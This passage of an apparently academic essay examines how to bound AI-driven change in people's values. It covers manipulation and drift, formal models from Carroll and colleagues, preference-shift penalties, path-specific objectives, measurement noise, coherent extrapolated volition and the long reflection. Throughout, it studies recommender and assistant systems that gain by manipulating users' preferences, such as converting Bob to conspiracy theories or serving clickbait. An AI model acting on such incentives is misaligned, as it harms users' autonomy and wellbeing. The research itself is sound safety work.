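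In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) discusses a broader version of the idea that defenders can keep up. The assumption is that a similarly sized group of humans could match any strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, and gain similar influence by using an analogous one. In the comments, Dai replies that people make mistakes, which an AI that defers to them will act on and hostile systems will exploit. People may also fail to understand a strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano shares some of this concern, and worries that people will hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. A contest over values adds a further obstacle, because someone who is morally uncertain cannot copy the strategy of refusing to change her mind without giving up the chance to learn.

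Dai's argument about manipulation is therefore a good reason to bound the means of influence. A bound on content might protect Marta too, but only by making her as closed to argument as the man who has stopped listening. Restrictions on means would have to apply to everyone. Dai has said he might accept manipulating people whose values are very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to manipulate him, but most parties to a serious moral dispute could say the same about their opponents.

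### Drift that nobody directs

Over a long period, values can also change a great deal without any manipulation, in ways that nobody chose. No generation decided that farming would replace foraging, or that states, slavery and steeper social hierarchies would spread afterwards. In an exchange on the forum LessWrong, Matthew Barnett attributes long-run drift to variation and selection. When some people or cultures spread faster than others, the traits that help them spread become more common, whether or not anyone values those traits. For example, a religion that encourages large families may grow even if it persuades no outsiders.

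Competition for status can have a similar effect. In *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, Dai uses "morality is scary" to describe his view that status games amplify random aspects of people's values, often with frightening results. If people gain status by being purer than others in their group, the standard of purity can keep rising past what any of them wanted.

AI could speed up both processes, and it could add a feedback loop by serving what people want and also shaping what they come to want. Most people might approve of the next change at each step, yet the people at the start might reject the final result completely. Suppose values move one unit per step. After a hundred steps, the typical distance from the start is $\sqrt{100} = 10$ units if every step goes in a random direction, but 100 units if selection pushes every step the same way. A hundred human generations take about 2,500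 years, but with AI the steps might take far less time.

Another participant in the LessWrong exchange doubted that humans' values could drift far once AI systems held economic and military power. The participant argued that whoever controlled the computing power and weapons would intervene if people went "beyond some desired bounds". Barnett answered that drift does not depend on humans being competitive and will continue unless a strong force prevents it.

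Powerful guardians could be such a force, so the objection is sound but incomplete. Someone has to decide which bounds are desirable, and the guardians' own values may drift, particularly if one AI builds its successor and fails to pass on all of its values. If the guardians never change, they risk lock-in, a state in which some set of values can no longer be revised. Barnett himself suspects that a permanent, very strict global regime against cultural, biological and artificial evolution could be worse than the drift it was meant to stop.

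It is also unclear how bad drift would be. A ten-year-old has good reason to avoid being hit by a car, even though she will probably care about different things at thirty. One participant used a case like this to argue that ordinary value change is very different from human extinction. Barnett replied that he meant changes as extreme, by present standards, as a takeover by AI that does not share human values. It is reasonable to worry about changes that large, but ordinary change from one generation to the next doesn't show that they will happen.

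Drift is harder to bound than manipulation because there may be no improper influence to forbid. A bound on speed gives people time to notice a change and object to it, but it does not limit the total change. A society allowed to move one unit a year can still move a hundred in a century. To prevent that, an overseer would have to limit the distance from the reference values, which is a bound on content.

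### Instinct as a check on reflection

The LessWrong commenter cousin_it argues that thinking harder about one's values can cause bad changes instead of preventing them, because reflection is "divergent and unsafe" while instincts act as safety checks. The commenter's example is someone whose grand theory of society requires killing a class of people to bring about a golden age, but whose gut feeling is that so much killing is wrong. If reasoning can lead almost anywhere, and basic moral instincts rule out some of the worst conclusions, then people should distrust reasoning that overrides a strong instinct.

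Long arguments are fragile. If each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is about 60%. But Dai replies that instincts are limited too, since they come from a narrow range of experience. He imagines a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures accidentally evolve. He asks whether the player may shut it down, and whether it matters if she saves it first but never plans to resume it, or if identical copies are running elsewhere. Most people's instincts give little guidance here, and leaving the game on may waste resources that could do more good.

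One participant tried to answer with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's principle that destroying a mind is wrong because it deprives society of a unique store of knowledge and experience. Dai objected with a case in which two creatures live on separate, isolated computers, and one can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. The principle seems to permit this, because the first creature never had access to the other's knowledge. Dai rejected the principle by intuition, even though the case is very unlike ordinary life. This supports part of cousin_it's claim, and Dai came to think that instinct and explicit reasoning should check each other.

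People should not treat instinct as decisive, however. Many people once felt disgust at marriages between black and white people, and they were wrong to trust it. The golden-age example mostly supports limits on what people do. An overseer could refuse to help with mass killing without limiting what anyone may think or come to value. It could also require a delay before irreversible action, so that instincts and other people's objections have time to influence the decision.

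### Changes that remove the wish to undo them

Some drugs already reduce appetite, and future drugs, genetic engineering or brain implants might change other desires directly. People usually correct a mistake because they still want something that the mistake prevents. If a change removes that desire, they may not reverse the mistake even when they have the technology to do so. For example, a society whose members were permanently happy on a drug without side effects might never ask whether this was the life they had wanted.

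Suppose someone is considering an edit to her desires. By her present standards, it has a 90% chance of making her life better by one unit a year and a 10% chance of making it worse by five units a year. If the edit lasts fifty years, its expected value is

$$50 \times (0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 5) = 20.$$

If she can recognise a bad edit after five years and undo it, the expected value is

$$0.9 \times 50 - 0.1 \times 5 \times 5 = 42.5.$$

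But if the edit also removes her wish to undo it, she will keep it even if it is bad, and the value falls back to 20. She could avoid this only with something like a trial that ends automatically and restores her old desires before she decides again.

Ordinary experience can also remove the wish to return to one's old values. At thirty-six, Marta does not want to be a pacifist again. But she may remember why she was one, her old friends can still argue with her, and any children she has will be born with the usual range of human dispositions. A direct edit could weaken the first two safeguards, and genetic engineering of a whole population could remove the third.

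Delay also causes harm, some of it irreversible. An alcoholic who desperately wants to lose the craving may die during a compulsory waiting period. Other people might reasonably want to be less cruel, or less inclined to dehumanise outsiders. So the argument supports restrictions on direct editing as a means, including trials and time limits, but not a general ban. It also supports one narrow bound on content, protecting people's ability and willingness to revise their values later.

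### What bounds would have done to moral progress

The most serious objection to bounds is that past generations would have used them to block changes we now regard as progress. An overseer in 1750 that took a slaveholding society's values as its reference would have treated abolition as drift. Its designers could have said that abolitionists were manipulating people with emotional appeals, that society was changing too fast and that decent people's instincts were against it. We have no good reason to think our own values are the first that deserve protection from change.

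A defender of bounds could reply that every generation approves of the changes that produced it, so our approval of abolition proves little. But then our approval of our present values, which a bound on content would protect, also proves little. Christiano has suggested the more limited position that we may have a reason to let later generations change their values because we have benefited from earlier generations' openness to change. This reason might cover ordinary cultural change but not new kinds of change, such as those that AI could cause.

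Some moral progress may also have consisted of changes in belief. A man who thinks members of another race are less than human may get to know some of them, realise he was wrong, and extend to them the concern he already had for other people. A bound on value change would not, in principle, apply to him, but an overseer might mistake his change of belief for a change in values, as it might with Marta's two histories, particularly if its designers shared his original belief.

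The objection is very strong against broad bounds on content, but a bound that protected people's ability to revise their values would not have blocked abolition. The objection is harder to assess for bounds on speed. Delaying abolition would have kept millions of people in slavery for longer, but a slower rise of Nazism might have given its opponents time to organise. Whether a general speed limit would do more good than harm depends on whether rapid changes are more often bad than good, and none of these arguments shows that they are.

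Bounds on the means of persuasion fare better than bounds on its conclusions, because the abolitionists could make their case with true testimony and open argument. But it matters who decides what counts as manipulation. In the 1830s, postmasters in the American South refused to deliver abolitionist pamphlets because they considered the pamphlets incitement. An overseer that judged methods by whether it liked the conclusions could have blocked them too.

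## How would a bound on value change be set and measured?

To limit how far someone's values may move, an overseer needs a way to measure the distance between two sets of values and a point to measure from. A simple mathematical model helps show why both are hard to choose, because anyone who uses it has to decide whose standards count when a person changes.

### A model in which the person changes

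Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. The reward function, which assigns the scores, stays the same throughout. If the scores stand for what a person cares about, researchers are assuming that the person's values never change.

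Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states of the outside world, $A$ is the set of actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of the person's possible states of mind. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each combination of next world state and next state of mind, given the current ones and the system's action. The person's standards can therefore change from step to step, and the system's actions can influence how they change.

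$\theta$ includes values, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person would score an event, because current methods for learning what people want cannot separate these. An overseer that put a bound on change in $\theta$ would therefore count the effects of a bad night's sleep as a change in the person.

In one of the paper's examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. He scores a day at $-100$ if the system shows him one and $+10$ if it doesn't. Seeing them converts him, and he then scores a day with them at $+100$ and a day without them at $-100$. No policy is best under both of Bob's reward functions. A single reward function that takes $\theta$ as an input would not help, because someone would still have to decide whether to score the day of his conversion by his old reward function or his new one.

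We also need a baseline to say that a system influenced Bob. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. They count a policy as influencing a person if it makes any sequence of the person's states of mind more or less likely than inaction would.

### Eight objectives and their failures

What should a system maximise if the person's reward function can change? Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

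| Objective | Standard for scoring each step | What goes wrong in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The reward function the person has at that step | The system converts Bob |
| Final reward | The one the person ends up with | The system converts Bob, even if it has only one step |
| Initial reward | The one the person started with | The system pushes Derek into a life he will hate |
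| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had under inaction | Derek again, and clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the system may not alter the natural path | Usually only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The present one, looking one step ahead | The system serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and Derek's case can still arise |
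| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

Real-time reward is close to what a recommender system maximises when it counts clicks over a long period. It can favour changing a person's values, even though it sounds reasonable to judge each moment by the self living through it. Converting Bob scores -100 on the first day and 100 on every later day, so over three days conversion scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. A system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead, as an assistant that expects to serve someone for ten years might, will have an incentive to cause the change if the person's long-run average score after it is higher than the best available without it.

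Shortening a recommender system's planning horizon does not reliably fix this. Clickbait scores well today but leaves people disillusioned with the feed later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will serve clickbait that a system optimizing over a longer horizon would mostly avoid.

Derek's case, which the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a problem for backward-looking objectives. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does not pursue it, but an AI could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it and score each step at $-10$. Judged by his initial values, the AI should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though this destroys the ambition it was serving. Scoring by his natural path gives the same answer, because he would keep his ambition if left alone.

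ParetoUD, which the paper itself proposes, is more cautious. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that every reward function the person could come to have scores the policy at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is inaction and $EU_\theta$ is the expected total score by reward function $\theta$. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one for which no other passing policy scores higher by some $\theta$ without scoring lower by another. This protects every version of the person, but it also gives each version a veto, including a converted Bob who doesn't yet exist. It can still permit odd results, as with Charlie, who wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. ParetoUD lets the AI make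 him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two, a result that Carroll and colleagues find hard to assess.

Diana's case is a reason to doubt that anyone will find a ninth objective that gets every case right. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when energised she wants them even for days when she will be tired. The paper gives her the same numbers as Bob. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to Bob's conversion, but an objective that uses only the numbers has to treat the two alike.

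Carroll and colleagues partly accept that a fuller model would include the differences between the cases that the numbers leave out, but they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information in practice. They conclude that there may be no definitive optimum when preferences change. Designers will have to choose between staying close to inaction and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. Still, they are cautiously optimistic, because people regularly help friends who are changing without a theory of how to do it.

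### The quiet life and the new life

An invented example shows how much the choice of objective matters. A person could live quietly or start a new life with a different job in a different city. Someone with outlook P rates a year of the quiet life at 6 and a year of the new life at 2. Someone with outlook Q rates the quiet year at 3 and the new one at 9. Left alone, the person keeps outlook P and lives quietly for ten years. If an assistant influences her, she lives quietly with outlook P in year 1, then adopts outlook Q and spends years 2 to 10 in the new life.

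Without influence, she scores $10 \times 6 = 60$. With influence, the total depends on who is scoring:

- by her initial values, $6 + 9 \times 2 = 24$;
- by her final values, $3 + 9 \times 9 = 84$;
- by the values she holds each year, $6 + 9 \times 9 = 87$.

Real-time and final reward therefore favour the influence, and initial reward opposes it. Natural shifts reward also scores the influence at 24 against 60 for inaction, because she would have kept outlook P without it. Constrained real-time reward rules out the influence, and so does ParetoUD, because the influence scores below inaction under outlook P. Myopic reward scores both options at 6 in year 1, so whether she changes depends on an incidental detail of the system's design. Privileged reward scores the influence at 24 against 60 for inaction if the designers consider P correct, and at 84 against 30 if they prefer Q.

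The 84 and the 60 are not on the same scale, though. Final reward compares a life rated under Q with a life rated under P, and the ratings under Q may be higher only because of the scale. If we halve all of Q's ratings, the person with outlook Q still prefers the new life by the same ratio, but the influence now scores 42 by her final values and 46.5 by the values she holds each year. Both scores are below 60, which reverses both verdicts.

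Asking the two selves to agree on a scale would not settle this either. Carroll and colleagues consider letting the unconverted Bob lower his score for conversion until the system has no reason to convert him. But the converted Bob could respond by raising his own score, and neither self would have a reason to stop.

### Three reference points

A bound avoids adding up scores across selves. Let $v_t$ be a list of the weights that someone gives to her various values on day $t$, and let $r_t$ be the reference values for that day. The overseer acts when the distance between them exceeds a limit:

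$$d(v_t, r_t) \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose that Marta's change happens much faster than in the original story. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weight she gives to nonviolence starts at 0.90 and falls by 0.002 a day. After a year it has fallen by $365 \times 0.002 = 0.73$, to 0.17. Without the assistant, the war on the news and her new family would have brought it down to 0.60 anyway. The same change then looks very different from each reference point:

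| Reference values | Distance after one year |
|---|---|
| Her starting values | 0.73 |
| The path without the system | 0.43 |
| Yesterday's values | 0.002 |

Measuring change from a person's starting values gives the firmest limit, because a series of small changes cannot add up to more than the limit allows. But the limit also applies to changes that come from learning. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, call initial preferences a "very crude" reference, and warn that a system designed only to stay close to them would actively keep people static. Using starting values can also preserve the results of earlier manipulation. If monitoring begins when someone is already a conspiracy theorist, the overseer will resist their recovery.

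Comparing Marta with the path she would have taken without the system isolates what the system has added, so it lets her change as much as her marriage and the news would have changed her. Nobody can observe that path, because Marta has the assistant. An overseer could estimate it from similar people who don't have one, as long as such people exist and don't spend their days talking to others who do. Even "doing nothing" can be hard to define. In the clickbait example, the 2024 paper treats showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice it describes as somewhat arbitrary. Using the path without the system as the reference also allows any change that would have happened anyway, including drift into values that Marta would have rejected at every earlier point.

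Yesterday's values are the easiest reference to maintain, but comparing against them lets small shifts add up. Marta's daily shift of 0.002 never exceeds a daily limit of 0.005, so she loses most of her pacifism without triggering an alarm. Keeping the total for a year within 0.1 would require a daily limit of about 0.00027. A woman who comes to care more about the sick in the week her father dies might also exceed the daily limit immediately, although her values have moved less in total than Marta's.

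Renewing the reference every year instead of every day slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Yearly renewal also has a weakness that Carroll and colleagues point out in systems that periodically relearn a person's preferences. Once Bob has changed, he will sincerely tell the system that he wants to stay as he is.

A workable bound would probably combine two limits. A loose one would cap how far people's values can move from an older set, and a tighter one would cap how far the system can shift them from where they would have been without it. The older set would need occasional renewal, and measuring distance can't settle whose consent should count for that, because it is a question of authority.

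The distance itself also needs a definition. If it simply adds up changes in the weights, a small change in Marta's nonviolence counts the same as a small change in her taste for tidy rooms. The 2022 paper measures distance by what people choose. For each choice, it takes the score by the person's current preferences, subtracts the score by the reference preferences, and adds up the differences:

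$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\, x_t^{\top} u_t - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{ref}} \,\right]$$

Here $x_t$ describes the item the person chose, $u_t$ her current preferences and $u_t^{\text{ref}}$ the reference preferences. Multiplying the item by a set of preferences gives its score. In the example of the two lives, each of the nine new years scores 9 by Q and 2 by P, a difference of 7, so the distance is $9 \times 7 = 63$.

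This captures how far the earlier self would disagree with what is happening, which matters, but it can miss a change in values completely. If the person adopts outlook Q and happens to stay in the quiet life, each year scores 3 by Q and 6 by P, so the total is $-27$. Her outlook has changed as much as before, yet she stays within any limit an overseer might set.

### Penalising the shift

A bound takes effect only when someone crosses it. A penalty lowers the system's score for any shift away from the reference, so the system has a reason to avoid small shifts too. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested such a penalty on simulated recommender systems, which can gain by changing people's tastes because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others.

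They first trained a model on records of what simulated users saw and chose. The model inferred the preferences behind the choices and predicted how these would develop under a new recommender, so that designers could examine its effects before releasing it. Next they defined "safe shifts", meaning changes they were willing to trust, and treated large departures from these as suspect. They used two references, the users' initial preferences and their "natural" shifts. For the natural shifts they took the preferences that users would develop if the recommendations were random. The recommender then maximised

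$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, x_t^{\top} u_t + \nu_1\, x_t^{\top} u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{rnd}} \,\right]$$

added up over time, where $u_0$ stands for the initial preferences and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ for the natural ones. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the two references matter, and in the experiment all three terms counted equally. These were the average scores:

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
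|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender moved users to one region of taste, where they were more predictable. They liked what it recommended, but their original selves would have been roughly indifferent. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to both references.

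The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained on exactly that sum. The stronger evidence is that the method still worked when the recommender was trained on the learned model instead of the users' true preferences, with the penalised version scoring 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. When the researchers also used the learned model to evaluate these recommenders, it ranked them correctly but scored the unpenalised one at 7.17, more than twice its true score. A correct ranking is enough for a designer choosing the better of two systems, but an overseer enforcing a bound needs the actual level, and this estimate was much too favourable to the unpenalised recommender, which the overseer would have most needed to stop.

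A penalty can also be outweighed. In the example of the two lives, with all three terms counting equally, the influence scores $87 + 24 + 24 = 135$ and leaving the person alone scores $3 \times 60 = 180$, so the penalty prevents the influence. But if outlook Q rated a year of the new life at 20 instead of 9, the influence would score higher, at $186 + 24 + 24 = 234$. A system can therefore outweigh the penalty if it can make people delighted enough with their new values, and this case worries defenders of bounds most. A hard limit on $D$ would still block the influence, because the distance rises from 63 to 162.

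Carroll and colleagues simulated all the users in this experiment and chose a setting that rewarded manipulating them. They defined the users' "preferences" as whatever predicts the next click, which they acknowledge is a poor measure of what people want in the long term. The results are therefore weak evidence about a value like nonviolence.

### Removing the reason to influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the system's incentive to change a person's values rather than limit the size of the change. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify how it should be and easy to damage on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. An assistant's action can raise its reward by a direct route, such as useful help, or through the delicate part, by changing the person so that she is easier to please.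 Farquhar and colleagues train the system only on reward that arrives by routes that bypass the delicate part. When they score an action, they replace the person's later values with those she would have had under some default action.

In their simplest example, an agent is trying to get an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The modified agent scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person has already fallen in by accident, the modified agent takes the short way.

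The same flexibility is useful with values. In the example of the two lives, the assistant would score the new life by outlook P, so it would gain nothing by changing the person's outlook to Q. If she came to hold outlook Q through a marriage, the assistant could help her with the new life and would have no reason to push her back to P. If the bound were measured from her starting values, the assistant would resist that change whatever caused it.

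This still requires a way to set the default values, however. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how values usually develop, or freezing the values at a fixed point such as the start. These options again measure change against either the path values would take without the system or the starting values, so the choice of reference remains.

A system with no reason to change people may also change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, and in this simulation that made them like it more.

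The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but survives a lot of clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter influences from many directions. But they say stability could fail if the content that interests someone most also happens to radicalise her, because a system designed only to interest her would then radicalise her. They know of no general way to prove that something is stable.

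The method is also hard to apply in practice. Designers have to decide which parts of a person are delicate and map what causes what. Beyond a single step, they cannot determine from experiments alone how much of an effect follows each causal path, so they have to rely on simulation or further assumptions. Simulation is feasible for ten types of imaginary user, but nobody has a simulation of ten years of Marta's life.

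Removing the incentive to manipulate someone looks like a better defence against manipulation than a bound on how far her values can move, because it leaves her free to change for other reasons. It doesn't protect her from drift that nobody directs, so somebody still has to measure how far her values have moved to guard against that.

### False alarms from unstable answers

People give different answers to the same moral question on different days, and an overseer could easily mistake this for a change in values. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people's answers change. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add.

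Each session contained 60 such comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order each time so that participants would not recognise the repeats. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers more often when the features conflicted than when almost all of them favoured the same patient. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the weight given to each feature was changing. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less often, but the correlation was only $-0.12$, so most of the disagreement had little to do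 with the passage of time.

They then divided participants at the median on two measures, how steady their answers were and how steady their models were. This put 147 people in the group that was steady on both, 153 in the group that was unsteady on both, and 49 and 55 in the two mixed groups. A model trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unsteady on both than for the group that was steady on both. Its predictions for the unsteady group also got worse over time in three of the four tests.

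Suppose an overseer puts six questions of this kind to someone every week and raises an alarm when two or more answers differ from her usual ones. Her values are perfectly steady, but each answer has some chance of differing, independently of the others. If the chance is 10%, the probability of an alarm in any week is

$$1 - 0.9^6 - 6 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.11,$$

which means about six false alarms a year. At 6% there would be two or three, and at 20% about eighteen. Now suppose the overseer checks 1,000 people once at the 10% rate, and the values of ten of them have really changed. About 113 of the other 990 would set off an alarm, so even if it caught all ten, more than nine alarms in ten would be false.

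An overseer that treated changed answers as a warning sign would also tend to wrongly interrupt the people who were taking hard questions seriously. Participants changed their answers more often when they found a comparison difficult, when they considered more features and, to a modest extent, when they thought for longer.

Asking more questions reduces the noise, but not enough for a daily limit. If the distance is the share of moral questions that someone answers differently from before, and each answer has a 10% chance of changing at random, the error with $n$ questions is about $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / n}$. To reduce the error to 0.005, the daily limit in Marta's case, the overseer would need 3,600 questions. Participants took about 22 minutes to answer 60, so Marta would spend 22 hours a day on the test, and the error would still be as large as the limit. But a shift of 0.73 over a year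 is easy to detect with a single session of 60 questions, where the error is about 0.04. Measuring over long intervals is therefore better, because it exposes creep and the change is large enough to measure.

An overseer could also measure how noisy each person's answers are. If someone gives two different answers to the same question within twenty minutes, her values have probably not changed in between. The overseer could use such differences as a baseline for that person and set her limit well above it.

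No number of repetitions would show whether a real change was good, or even what kind of change it was. In two of the four groups, people came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or working out what they really thought. A system should probably ignore the change in the first case and respect it in the second, but the choices look the same in both. The study also lasted only days and used laypeople and imaginary patients, so it is better evidence about noise than about lasting moral change.

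For this reason, Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. Marta's assistant could ask her why she answers differently now. That would take far less time than 3,600 questions, but she might choose her words more carefully once she knew they counted towards a limit.

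## Why should values reached by long reflection count for more?

A bound measures how far Marta has moved from her reference values, but not whether her new values are better. People who favour reflection judge that by comparing her values with her idealised values, the ones she would hold if she had better information, had considered more arguments and knew herself better. On this view, she has corrected a mistake if she is closer to those values at thirty-six than she was at twenty-six, and made one if she is further away, however content she feels.

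Nobody can directly observe a person's idealised values, so the standard is only as good as the procedure for finding them. In one well-known proposal, an AI predicts what people would want after reflecting. In another, humanity reflects for itself and puts off its biggest decisions for thousands of years.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, asked what goal people should give a superintelligent AI, assuming they knew how to give it one. He didn't trust any group of programmers, including his own, to write down the right moral principles, so he proposed a procedure instead.

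He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond, believes it is in box A and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Box A is Fred's decision, but Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The procedure applies the same idea to much harder questions, roughly as follows:

1. The AI models each person's mind in detail.
2. It corrects the false beliefs in each model.
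3. It gives each modelled person more time and ability to think.
4. It takes account of the kind of person each one wishes to be.
5. It lets the modelled people influence one another, since people develop morally in company.
6. It looks for wishes on which they strongly agree, and acts only on those.
7. It asks whether they would want this procedure at all, and replaces it if they would prefer another.

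In an example of the fourth step, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The AI can detect that Fred's real motive is hatred. It can also detect that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, that he hopes one day to hate nobody, and that this hope would grow stronger over the years. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition.

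Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later account of the same idea, lists three ways to extend a person: more knowledge, more arguments and more self-knowledge. For example, someone who campaigns to ban green shoes may think she does it for the public good. If she saw a printout of her own emotions, she might find mostly bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and give up the campaign. The entry adds that the AI has to separate valid arguments from ones that merely change minds, because a spinning pattern of pixels might change someone's mind by disrupting her brain. The AI would tell them apart using standards that people endorse.

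Agreement in the sixth step depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them, so a weak, confused wish of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear wish of 10%. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

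The rule for combining wishes can go badly wrong, though. A note that Yudkowsky added to that entry in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in one proposed rule, under which representatives of different views negotiate, and a randomly chosen one decides everything if they fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If all the others would choose heaven for everybody, then someone in the 99% can expect

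$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$$

from a failed negotiation. She would do better to accept almost any deal, so the 1% could demand nearly everything. Reflection doesn't remove this problem, because the 1% still want the same thing after reflecting.

### Spread, muddle and distance

An AI can be wrong about what someone would want, and the person may not have a settled volition. Yudkowsky suggests three quantities to help the AI decide when not to act.

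Spread is how unpredictable the result is. If the AI can predict only that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one but complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

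All three weaken the case for acting, but more so when the AI would be steering people towards something than when it would be preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves will care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. When spread and muddle together become too great, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

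If the AI predicted that Marta would return to pacifism in half of her possible futures, these rules would require it to leave her alone on that subject. They might still allow it to warn her before she did something she would regret in nearly all her possible futures.

Yudkowsky holds people to a stricter rule than a superintelligence. In his view, a helpful friend should act on what Fred would want only as far as Fred readily agrees, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too inclined to interfere in their lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. The first reason applies equally to any AI that predicts people badly, so Marta's assistant should follow the rule for friends.

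Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky revised part of it because he worried that if every large change needed broad agreement, people would be stuck with the programmers' first definition of volition. He made the rules on agreement and influence optional, so that a strong enough majority of idealised wishes might rewrite the whole procedure. This makes mistakes in the initial design easier to correct but weakens the protection against acting on a bad prediction. The Arbital entry recommends coherent extrapolated volition only for people extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal, and not for the first advanced AI they build.

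### The long reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose that people do the thinking themselves. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes three stages. Humanity first reduces the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes to a very low level, then works out what is of value, and only afterwards uses the universe's resources accordingly.

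The entry also collects estimates of how long the middle stage should last. Ord writes of "centuries (or more)", a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford gives perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill suggested perhaps a million. Nobody derived these figures from an estimate of how fast people make moral progress, so they mainly show how long a delay each writer would accept.

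*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces two interviews in which MacAskill describes the conditions for such a reflection. Extinction risk should be close to zero, and people should have far better technology and a much better understanding of the world. They might also have dealt with the worst problems of the present, such as poverty. He imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, with AI systems supplying arguments while people make the judgements.

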